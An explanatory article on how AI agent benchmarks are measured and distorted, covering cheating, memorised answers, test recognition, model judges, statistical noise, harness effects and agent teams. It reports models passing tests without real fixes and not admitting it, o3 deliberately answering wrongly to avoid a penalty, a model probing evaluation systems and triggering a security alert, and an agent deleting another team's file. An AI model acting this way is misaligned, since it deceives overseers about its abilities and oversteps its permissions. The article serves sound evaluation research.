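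Successful cheating was rare in CAISI's records. Across 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, reviewers confirmed five passes in which o4-mini had satisfied the tests without fixing the problem, and two in which o3 had looked at a later version of the code. These cases added at most one percentage point to either model's score. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases, and the models date from 2025.

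More recent models still try to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model the UK institute checked did so in some of its hacking tests. The rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability, and AISI suspects that it depends more on how a developer trains its models. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

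A faulty task can provoke cheating by leaving an agent no honest way to pass. In one of AISI's cases, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model was so persistent that it tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside and set off a security alert.

The widest comparison between models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon is at 8.0%. Gray Swan also counts overstepping as cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

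These rates don't necessarily mean that benchmark scores are inflated, because a shortcut raises a score only where the grader accepts it. But they are a strong reason not to assume that f is the same for every agent. Suppose two agents each solve half of the tasks without shortcuts, and the grader accepts a shortcut that one agent uses in 2% of the runs it would otherwise fail and the other uses in 60%. Their reported scores will be 51% and 80%.

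### Answers from the training data

An agent may write the fix from memory, without looking anything up, if its model trained on the project's later code. Such memorization was one of OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in 2026. A memorized fix is harder to detect than a search for the answer because the log contains no suspicious step and looks like skilled programming.

If an agent's model has memorized a share q of the tasks and the agent passes all of those, its score is q + (1 − q)J, where J is its true pass rate. An agent with a true rate of 60% would score 68% if its model had memorized a fifth of the tasks. Outsiders rarely know q because they can't inspect the training data. They can compare scores on tasks written before and after the model was trained, but a lower score on the new tasks may only mean that those tasks are harder. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private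 so that they don't end up in training data. This helps, but testing a commercial model still means sending the tasks to the company that runs it.

Test answers can also leak through the harness. Kapoor and colleagues tested several models on τ-bench's airline tasks, using a harness from the benchmark's official code that shows the model a few worked examples. Some of these examples were tasks from the test itself. The team had to discard all of these runs, which had cost about $1,000. This leak was visible in the logs because the examples were in the model's input.

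### When the agent recognises the test

Recognition distorts a result only if two things hold. The agent must spot tests more often than it mistakes real work for a test, and it must behave differently when it thinks that it is in one. For any behaviour, the gap between test and real use is

(r_test − r_use) × (V_recognised − V_unrecognised)

where r is how often the agent believes it is in a test, and V is how often it shows the behaviour with and without that belief.

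In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, r was at least 98.9% in conventional tests, 5.4% in real use and 5.1% in reruns of real conversations. If an airline agent with the same values of r broke the refund policy in 1% of the conversations it took for tests and in 5% of all others, a conventional test would find violations in about 1.0% of conversations. The rate would be 4.8% both in real use and in reruns.

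The values for V are invented, and V is the hard part to measure. GPT-5.2 was also asked directly whether it was in a test. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task such as changing a flight.

The distortion can also make an agent look worse than it is. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer science questions incorrectly, because it expected a penalty for doing too well. The only evidence was in its written reasoning, since the answers alone don't show whether a mistake was deliberate.

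### Does it matter how the agent got there?

People who build these tests disagree about whether a grader should look at anything besides the result. Kirgis and colleagues summarise one position as "a win is a win", meaning that an unforeseen shortcut is a sign of ability and testers should not dictate how the agent succeeds. They reply that a test exists to predict how the agent will do later, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the model, the harness or the environment.

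CAISI's definition suggests a sensible way to judge a shortcut, by whether it would also be available in real work. If the airline keeps a table of refund amounts, an agent that looks up the $70 instead of calculating it has done well. But a pass is no evidence that the agent can handle real refunds if it took the figure from the benchmark's answer file, because real work has no such file.

Skipped checks are harder to catch, because the result may still be what the customer wanted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks with traps of this kind. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the third-quarter plan, and the thread contains two messages from Alice with that subject. Forwarding either of them without asking counts as an unauthorised action. An end-state check would pass the agent whenever it guessed right, which would be half the time if the two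 messages were equally likely to be the one the user meant. It would take many runs for the success rate to reveal that the agent was guessing, whereas a single trajectory shows it.

So the process matters even to someone who cares only about results, because an agent that passes by a lucky guess may guess wrong next time and send the wrong email. But it's also a mistake to prescribe every step. Vaghasiya and colleagues list graders that accept only one sequence of actions among the causes of wrong verdicts, and matching steps against recorded runs has the same weakness. It's better to forbid particular acts, such as issuing a refund before the customer says "yes", which a program can detect from the timestamps.

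The trajectory also shows which failures are much more harmful than others. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent gets zero whether it gives up or leaks a customer's card details. In the airline runs that Kirgis and colleagues examined, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often. The airline would do best to report both the plain success rate and how many runs succeeded without a violation.

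### Language models as judges

A program can compare timestamps but can't decide whether the agent explained a fee clearly, and people don't have time to read thousands of trajectories. Testers therefore use a language model as a judge. The judge receives the task, the policy, the whole trajectory and a *rubric*, a written procedure for reaching a verdict.

Kirgis and colleagues used a judge to find faulty tasks. The judge first checks that the run failed. If the agent clearly broke the policy or ignored what the customer asked for, the judge attributes the failure to the agent and stops. Otherwise it checks whether the answer key conflicts with the policy or the database, or whether an instruction has more than one reasonable meaning. It must cite passages from the trajectory. To write the rubric, the researchers started with a broad question, read examples and narrowed the question each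 time a case confused them.

The researchers then compared two judges' verdicts on the 50 airline tasks with their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged nine sound ones. GPT-5 found 23 and flagged 12 sound ones. Sonnet agreed with the researchers on 80% of the tasks, close to the 82% agreement between the researchers and the Amazon team, so judges can be about as good as a second team of people. However, random flags would agree with the researchers half the time here, which makes the 80% less impressive. The researchers had also seen the judges' flags before settling on their own verdicts, which probably raised the agreement.

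Many checks of judges cover only one kind of error. Kapoor and colleagues had people review runs that a judge had flagged for various behaviours, and between 87% and 100% of the flags were correct. They didn't measure how many cases the judge had missed, because that would have meant reading long, unflagged trajectories.

A judge's grading can also vary between runs. On LiveMCPBench, a language model writes new criteria for every task on each run, then grades against them. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread comes from the agent. If it had the same 69.4% chance of passing each of the 95 tasks, luck alone would give a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and the observed figure was 5.4. Isolating the judge's effect would require grading one fixed set of trajectories repeatedly.

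In their own benchmark, programs check the facts first, and a language model judges only matters such as tone and can't overturn a failed check. The verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 runs, and the other 19 were all too strict. The design is sensible, but the experts found only 55 failed runs in that set, so the benchmark could wrongly pass up to about 5% of failed runs without this test revealing it.

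A team can estimate the errors of any grader by having people read a random sample of its passes and a random sample of its failures. If they reject a share x of the passes and accept a share y of the failures, then

J = P(1 − x) + (1 − P)y

In the example with a reported rate of 35.5%, reviewers would reject about 19.7% of the passes and accept about 2.3% of the failures, so the estimated success rate is 0.355 × 0.803 + 0.645 × 0.023 ≈ 30%. With 200 runs in each sample, the margin of error from the review is about ±2.4 points. Experts in the study by Vaghasiya and colleagues needed about 11 minutes per run, so reviewing 400 runs would take roughly 72 hours. The estimate holds only for the agent that produced the runs, because a new agent may fail in ways that the grader detects more or less reliably, or use a shortcut that the old one never tried.

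### Catching the faults

The easiest checks don't need an agent. Chen's suite includes a run that does nothing, which the grader must fail whenever the task requires a change, and the reference solution, which it must pass. The grader must also give the same verdict when it scores the same run twice, and it must leave the database unchanged. Chen tested the suite by planting seven types of fault in graders, and it caught 54 of the 57 variants that made a detectable difference.

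*Veritas* tried other solutions on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks where the reference solution passed the official tests. The tests accepted 44 of these other solutions, but ten of the 44 didn't meet every requirement. The reference solution itself failed the tests on 22 of 66 tasks and produced no verdict on another ten, though the paper's own set-up may have caused some of these results.

It makes sense to start with the logs of tasks that almost every agent fails, especially if stronger agents do worse on them than weaker ones. That pattern led Kirgis and colleagues to many of the faulty airline tasks. Shortcuts, however, have to be looked for in the runs that passed. AISI runs an automatic monitor over the trajectories and reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, and it still treats the monitor's count as a minimum. If a task doesn't need the internet, cutting off access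 removes many opportunities for shortcuts.

Logs are much less useful for detecting when an agent has remembered the answers or recognised that it is being tested, because it may do nothing unusual. A good way for the airline to address both problems is to write new tasks every month from recent customer requests, with the customers' details removed, and keep them private. No model will have trained on last week's flight changes, and requests in customers' own words look less like a test than requests its staff invent.

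## How many tasks, runs and harnesses does a ranking need?

Suppose the airline writes 50 new tasks from last month's requests, and its agent passes 30 of them. On 50 other requests from the same month, the agent might have passed 26 or 34, even with a perfect grader. A rival agent that passes 33 of the original 50 may be better, worse or equally good. How far the airline can trust the ranking depends on how many tasks it uses, how many times each agent attempts them, and whether it wants to rank models or complete agents.

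### Noise from tasks and noise from runs

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two reasons a score may change between repeats of a test. The agent may do better or worse on the same tasks, or the new test may contain different tasks. Suppose the tester draws M tasks at random from a large population and runs the agent N times on each. The agent's success probability on a task, ρ, has mean μ and variance τ² across the population.

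On a single task, the share of passes in N runs scatters around ρ with variance ρ(1 − ρ)/N, like the share of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The task's own ρ scatters around μ with variance τ². These two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and averaging over M independent tasks divides the sum by M:

Var = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M

The square root of this is the *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true one.

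For the airline's 50 tasks, let μ be 0.6 and τ² be 0.09. The average of ρ² is then μ² + τ² = 0.45, so E[ρ(1 − ρ)] = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. With one run per task, the standard error is √(0.24/50), or 6.9 percentage points. Five runs per task reduce it to 4.9 points, and infinitely many would reduce it only to 4.2. That remaining error comes from the choice of tasks, so only more tasks can reduce it. If the airline has 250 runs to use, running 250 tasks once gives a smaller standard error (3.1 points) than running 50 tasks five times (4.9 points). However, it needs repeated runs if it also wants to estimate pass^k.

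If the airline only wants the success rate on these particular 50 tasks, τ² drops out of the calculation. The standard error is then 2.4 points with five runs per task, and it approaches zero as the number of runs increases. Both error bars are correct, but for different claims, so a leaderboard should label which one it shows.

A common mistake is to count repeated runs as if they were new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error for the wider population was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

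### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Two agents usually find the same tasks hard. If both attempt the same tasks, much of the luck in choosing the tasks cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The variance of the gap is

Var(gap) = (τ_d² + v/N) / M

where τ_d² is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two agents' success probabilities, and v is the sum of their two averages of ρ(1 − ρ).

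Suppose the airline's second agent has the same μ and τ² as the first, and the correlation between their success probabilities is 0.9. Then τ_d² = 0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.018, and v = 0.30. With five runs per task, the gap has a standard error of 3.9 points if the agents share the same 50 tasks and 6.9 if each has its own 50. With one run per task, the standard errors are 8.0 and 9.8. Pairing therefore helps more once repeated runs have reduced the run-to-run noise.

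Milletarì and Kundu used pairing to compare a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning, on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. In retail, its success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.9%. Each rate had a standard error of about 4 points, so on separate sets of tasks a gap of 3.9 points could easily have been chance. They report a paired standard error of only 0.8 points. Run-to-run noise alone would produce about that much with 20 runs per task, so the figure seems to apply only to these 98 retail tasks, not to retail tasks in general. The fine-tuned model did better on 45 of them and worse on 16, and another set might have had a different balance.

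If two agents each have only one run per task, the comparison depends entirely on the tasks where one passes and the other fails. McNemar's test treats each of these tasks as a coin toss. Suppose the agents differ on six of 45 tasks. If one agent wins all six, the probability that equally good agents would produce a result this lopsided is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If it wins five and loses one, the probability is 22%, even though it leads by nine percentage points.

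The spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeats of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

full repeats, where σ is that standard deviation. At σ = 1.5, this means two repeats for a difference of five points, nine for two points and 36 for one point. Nine repeats by two agents add up to 9,000 runs, which would cost about $16,600 at the average price per run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Even then, the result would apply only to those 500 tasks.

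An agent's average score can also stay steady while the set of tasks it solves changes from run to run. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports an average of 17.9% over six runs on SWE-bench Lite, with a standard deviation of half a point, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to measure the spread on their own tasks before believing a gain of two or three points, since the spread on SWE-bench Verified may not apply to other tasks.

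### A ranking of models or of agents?

The results of Bjarnason and colleagues also depended on the harness, which was either their own minimal nano-agent or the more elaborate R2E-Gym. These are the average success rates at the temperatures that the models' developers recommend:

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

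Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32.1 points in nano-agent and by 0.5 in R2E-Gym. With ten repeats, the standard error of each gap is at most 0.7 points, so Devstral-2 is clearly the better choice for nano-agent. If these two harnesses are treated as a sample of harnesses in general, the average lead is 16.3 points, with a standard error of 15.8. The 20,000 runs by these two models therefore don't establish which is better across harnesses, and another 20,000 in the same two harnesses wouldn't either.

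An airline that buys a finished agent needs to know how the whole system ranks, because it benefits even if the model does well only in the harness that comes with it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) goes further, arguing that a benchmark score is well defined only as a property of the agent.

Researchers often want to know something different, such as whether a new training method produced a better model, and they want an answer that doesn't depend on one harness. A company that expects to change its harness wants this too. Popular harnesses have more than two new releases a day, according to work cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), so a ranking of complete systems can go out of date quickly.

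### How much the harness matters

Some reported harness effects are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept the harness but changed how it handled a long history, shortening old tool results and reacting when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a context limit of 20,480 tokens, the agent solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43.

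Other comparisons find much smaller differences between harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most eight percentage points between harnesses, and most of these differences were within the noise, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. On this evidence, a buyer has more reason to compare harnesses on cost than on success rate.

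Liu and Han reran the same agents with nothing changed, a control that most such studies lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on up to 445 others. Changing the harness altered the verdict on a median of 13% of the hard tasks, and so did repeating the test unchanged. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over the four models (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2), even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line.

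They also found exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. They link this to answers cut off at the output limit, which OpenCode doesn't continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. A ranking of these two models would depend on which harness the tester used, though neither OpenCode nor mini-SWE-agent is better in general.

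These results are more consistent than they seem. Liu and Han compared mature coding products, and capable models apparently work adequately in any of them. The harness matters more when context is scarce, when an output limit cuts off answers or when the software suits one model badly. A poor connection between the harness and the benchmark can also look like a harness effect. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. The effect may also vary by subject. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, the difference between Claude Code and Codex depended on both the model and the scientific field.

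### Separating the model from the harness

Generalizability theory is a way to estimate how well a ranking would hold if conditions changed. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on measuring behaviour. An exam mark, for example, depends on the student, the questions and the examiner. The theory divides the variation in marks among these sources, then estimates how well the marks would rank students if other examiners set other questions.

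Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply it to agents, with models as the students, tasks as the questions and harnesses as the examiners. Their coefficient is

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

It runs from 0 to 1. Signal is what the ranking is meant to measure, and noise is anything else that can change the order.

A model's result on a task depends on how hard the task is, how able the model is and how good the harness is. It also depends on how well each pair of these suits each other, such as a model that is unusually good at one task or works unusually well in one harness. If all models attempt the same tasks in the same harnesses, a hard task or a poor harness shifts them all equally and leaves the order alone. Only the parts specific to a model can change it. With n_i tasks and n_a harnesses, the reliability of a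 ranking of models is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i · n_a))

σ²_M is the variance in ability between models. σ²_IM measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, σ²_MA how much they differ in which harnesses suit them, and σ²_e is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks the two terms divided by n_i, but not the harness term. With infinitely many tasks, reliability reaches a ceiling of

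σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/n_a)

A ranking of complete agents has no such ceiling below 1, because the harness's quality and its fit with the model count as signal, and enough tasks will average out all of the noise.

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from 29,923 runs on HAL's nine benchmarks, covering 13 harnesses and 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model). Because each outcome is a pass or a fail, they measured the variances in log-odds of passing, ln(p/(1 − p)), rather than percentage points.

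Rankings of complete agents had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 across the benchmarks, while those of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.84 on CORE-Bench Hard. Using infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, from 0.57 to 0.67 on τ-bench's airline tasks.

On GAIA, complete agents can be ranked with a reliability of 0.99, but Hardy and colleagues report only 0.33 for ranking models. Differences in ability between models account for about 4.2% of the total variance, and the fit between model and harness accounts for 7.9%. With one harness, the reliability of a model ranking therefore cannot exceed 4.2/(4.2 + 7.9) ≈ 0.35. This is close to the reported 0.33, so the published figures seem to describe a ranking made in a single harness. Two harnesses would raise the ceiling to 0.52, and it would take eight to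 pass 0.8. GAIA's 165 tasks are already enough, since by the published estimates infinitely many would raise reliability only from 0.318 to 0.325.

Even a coefficient of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the top agent is ranked correctly, because the coefficient describes the whole field and is high when the agents differ widely. At 0.94, the standard deviation of the noise is still a quarter of the standard deviation of the agents' true scores, which is more than enough to swap two agents with similar true scores. If all the agents are very similar, even an excellent benchmark will have a lower coefficient.

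### Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks

Some models are better at programming and others at web searches, so a ranking from one benchmark may not match the ranking from another. If the aim is to rank models on varied work, these strengths are another kind of noise, which the tester can average out by using more benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues project that moving the same number of tasks from one benchmark to all nine would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Most of this gain follows from their average estimates for the pooled data. The variance between models is 0.61. For a model's fit with the benchmark it is 0.27, for its fit with the harness 0.13, and for its fit with the particular combination of the two 0.30. Assuming enough tasks to make the remaining noise negligible, these figures give:

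| Design | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|
| One benchmark, one harness | 0.46 |
| One benchmark, nine harnesses | 0.66 |
| Nine benchmarks, one harness | 0.76 |
| Nine benchmarks, two harnesses | 0.84 |

By this calculation, adding benchmarks helps more than adding harnesses at first, but a second harness is a sensible next step after nine benchmarks. This holds only if the new benchmarks distinguish models about as well as the existing ones do. Reliability fell most when Hardy and colleagues left out CORE-Bench Hard, the most informative of the nine. They also repeated the analysis on Harbor Index, a collection of 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks, and again found that breadth helped.

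Breadth can also save money. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark, at $8,144, would give a reliability of about 0.71. They tested this by drawing small samples of tasks 500 times. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the average rank correlation with the full results was 0.93, but the top model changed in about one sample in six. With 30 tasks, it changed in about one in a hundred. Fifteen tasks per benchmark are therefore enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but 30 are better for identifying the best model.

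A stable ranking could still be wrong, so Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates of model ability with four outside benchmarks. The estimates agreed with the outside rankings better than plain average scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. But three of the four benchmarks shared only six or seven models with HAL, and the difference on each benchmark could have been due to chance.

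### What such sparse data can support

Only nine of the 54 models ran on all nine benchmarks, and 11 of the 13 harnesses were used on only one. Only two of 24 models ran in both harnesses on SWE-bench Verified Mini, and only one of 13 did on USACO, a set of programming problems, so these two benchmarks provide almost no direct evidence about which models suit which harness. GAIA provides more, with 13 of 21 models run in both harnesses.

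Hardy and colleagues fill the gaps by assuming that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution, independent of the others, and that the harnesses are a fair sample of the ones people use. The assumption about the harnesses is doubtful because each benchmark has only two or three, usually a general-purpose harness and one or two built for that benchmark. These probably differ more from each other than two commercial coding products do, which may be why Liu and Han found smaller effects. The harnesses for τ-bench's airline tasks also include a "few-shot" harness, apparently the one whose worked examples contained tasks from the test. If so, leaked answers account for some of the harness effect there.

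The method also can't correct for selective testing, such as a developer submitting a model only in the harness where it does best. Because few agents attempted the same task twice, it can't separate run-to-run variation from the remaining noise.

The uncertainty is correspondingly wide. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two randomly chosen harnesses would agree on the ranking of models. For Online Mind2Web the estimate is 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. For CORE-Bench Hard it is 0.85, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.95. It is safe to conclude that harnesses agree much better on some benchmarks than on others, and that more tasks can't make up for having only one harness. The number of harnesses a benchmark needs is far less certain, including the estimate of eight for GAIA.

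### Choosing tasks, runs and harnesses for a claim

The airline should first write down the claim it wants to make, including the smallest difference that would change its decision. "Agent B handles our customers' requests at least five points better than agent A" is specific enough. This claim is about complete agents, so the airline tests each one in the harness it would use. The claim also covers future requests, so τ_d² has to stay in the formula.

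Next, the airline runs a pilot, perhaps 50 shared tasks with five runs per agent, to estimate τ_d² and v. It has to subtract the run-to-run noise when it estimates τ_d², because the observed gaps contain both. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ, it then needs about

M = 7.84 × (τ_d² + v/N) / Δ²

tasks. With the earlier values of 0.018 and 0.30, a five-point difference requires about 1,000 tasks with one run per agent, or 245 tasks with five.

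Which is cheaper depends on the price of a task. If the tasks already exist, the airline should run as many different ones as it can before repeating any. If it has to write them, repeating runs can be the better bargain. The cheapest number of runs per task is

N = √[(v/τ_d²) × (cost of a new task / cost of one run by both agents)]

Suppose a task costs $20 to write and check, and running both agents on it once costs $4 in total. Then N is about nine runs per task, and the airline needs 161 tasks, for a total of about $9,000. With one run per task, the same precision would cost about $24,000, mostly for writing and checking tasks.

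A claim about models needs more than one harness. The pilot should run every model in at least two, and include a repeat of each agent with nothing changed, so that the airline can tell a harness effect from ordinary noise. To reach a reliability of r, the number of harnesses has to be at least

n_a = [r/(1 − r)] × (σ²_MA/σ²_M)

even with unlimited tasks. If that is more than the airline can afford, it can limit the claim to the harnesses it tested. A claim about varied work needs several benchmarks in the same way.

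The first formula applies if the airline only wants to know whether an agent reaches 80%, because there is no second agent to cancel out the luck of the task selection. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were much less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. A score of 83% on 50 tasks can't establish that the true rate is above 80%.

The published result should include the number of tasks, the number of runs and the standard error. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, also recommends that leaderboards require entries to state the exact model and the versions of the harness, environment and dataset. Without those details, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether a later change in the score came from the model.

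Ranking ten agents means comparing 45 pairs. At the usual 5% risk of a false alarm per pair, about two pairs would seem to differ even if all ten agents were equally good. The airline can apply a stricter threshold to each comparison, as Liu and Han do, and let agents share a rank when the test shows no clear difference between them.

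## Do several agents do better than one on the same budget?

The airline may test a team of agents as if it were one agent. A single agent could handle a whole flight change, or one agent could search for flights while another works out the refund and a third checks the policy. A team usually makes more model calls, so a higher success rate may only reflect the extra calls the airline paid for.

### Ways to organise a team

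With *independent attempts*, several agents each do the whole task separately, and a vote or a judge picks one result. A *coordinator with workers* splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In *peer discussion*, agents criticise one another's proposals for a few rounds before settling on an answer. A *fixed pipeline* sends the work through set stages, each starting from the previous stage's output. Many teams mix these protocols.

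Supporters of teams argue that agents can search in parallel, each with its own short history, and that a second agent may catch a mistake the first one missed. Critics reply that messages between agents use tokens and leave out information, and that a problem may go unfixed if no agent is responsible for it.

The benefit of voting depends on the agents making different mistakes. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse, at 35.2%. If the agents always make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do, the majority is no more accurate than a single agent.

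### The single agent needs a second try

A fair comparison gives the single agent and the team the same model, tools, tasks and total budget. The team's total must include the coordinator's messages and everything each member reads. The single agent must be free to spend the whole budget, by working longer or trying again.

Retrying is very effective if the agent can check its work. With a 60% success rate, independent attempts and a perfect check, its pass@3 is 93.6%. It uses an average of 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 attempts, because it stops at the first success. But the check must be available in real use. An airline agent has no answer key, though it could draft a flight change in a copy of the database and compare the draft with the policy.

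Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made the best-known case for this baseline, with tests from 2024. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and let GPT-4 try up to five times if its code failed the example tests in the problem. A variant called "warming" also raised the temperature on later attempts. These are average results over five runs, with the cost of the whole benchmark:

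| Method, all with GPT-4 | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion (reviews its failures) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (debugs step by step) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (searches many versions) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LATS cost more than 50 times as much as warming and was less accurate. These designs are elaborate harnesses rather than teams of agents, and HumanEval suits retrying unusually well because every problem comes with example tests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such methods may help on harder programming tasks. Still, anyone who reports a gain from a team should show that the team beats the same model given a few more attempts.

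### Where teams gained and lost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two benchmarks each lacked one model, which left 260 combinations of design, benchmark and model. The teams usually had three workers. In three of the designs, they worked independently, reported to a coordinator, or discussed the task as peers. The fourth, a hybrid, had a coordinator and some messages between peers. The software joined the independent workers' outputs together without a vote, so this was a weak version of that design.

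The average success rates, some of them calculated from rounded percentage changes, were:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Coordinator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 21% | 32% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
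| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Peer discussion was the best design on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%) and WorkBench (66.4%). The last two rows are based on only 20 tasks per combination, with a typical 95% interval of about ±20 points, so their small differences could easily be due to chance.

The gap between finance and PlanCraft is too large to dismiss in this way. A question about a merger splits into news, company filings and effects on operations, and three agents can study these at once. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. An ordinary flight change is more like PlanCraft, because the refund depends on the new fare and the booking depends on the customer's consent.

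Kim and colleagues write that they matched total reasoning tokens, but other figures in the paper don't fit this. They capped the single agent at 10 iterations, while peer discussion allowed 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and the coordinator's workers had up to 3 × 5 × 3 = 45. Their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens also imply that the coordinator's team used about three times as many tokens as the single agent. The teams' losses on PlanCraft are therefore stronger evidence against teams. Their gain in finance is less certain, because a single agent with 45 iterations might have closed part of the gap.

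### How errors spread

A worker's mistake can pass into the final answer if nobody checks it. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for peer discussion and 4.4 times for a coordinator. These numbers are estimates, from the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how much more often teams failed. The paper's average success rates imply that independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the 53.4% for single agents. Teams with a coordinator failed 53.7%.

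Coordination changed the kinds of error agents made. In 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, agents working alone left out information they had already established, and a coordinator reduced this to 8.3%. But coordination also introduced new failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% with a simple coordinator and 12.4% in the hybrid design.

The paper also proposes a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, since there is less left to gain, but the statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The rule depends on an interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents, which is no longer statistically significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). Only the simpler finding, that success rates are higher on benchmarks where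 a single agent already does well, holds up after the correction. Peer discussion also improved on the single agent in WorkBench, where the single agent's success rate was already well above 45%.

### Stronger models and stricter budgets

Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on 100 BrowseComp-Plus tasks. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% alone to 48% with the best of four team designs, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. Picking the best of four noisy scores can inflate the result by up to about five points here, so the gain for GPT-5.2 could easily be chance. The 14-point gains for the two Gemini models are less likely to be. Their formula had picked the best design in 87% of held-out cases among the original models, but for all three new models it picked the hybrid, which was never the best.

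Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set stricter limits. They gave one model call or a whole team the same maximum number of "thinking" tokens, the text a model generates before its answer. Their questions required several linked facts but no tools. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the results were:

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Best of five team designs |
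|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
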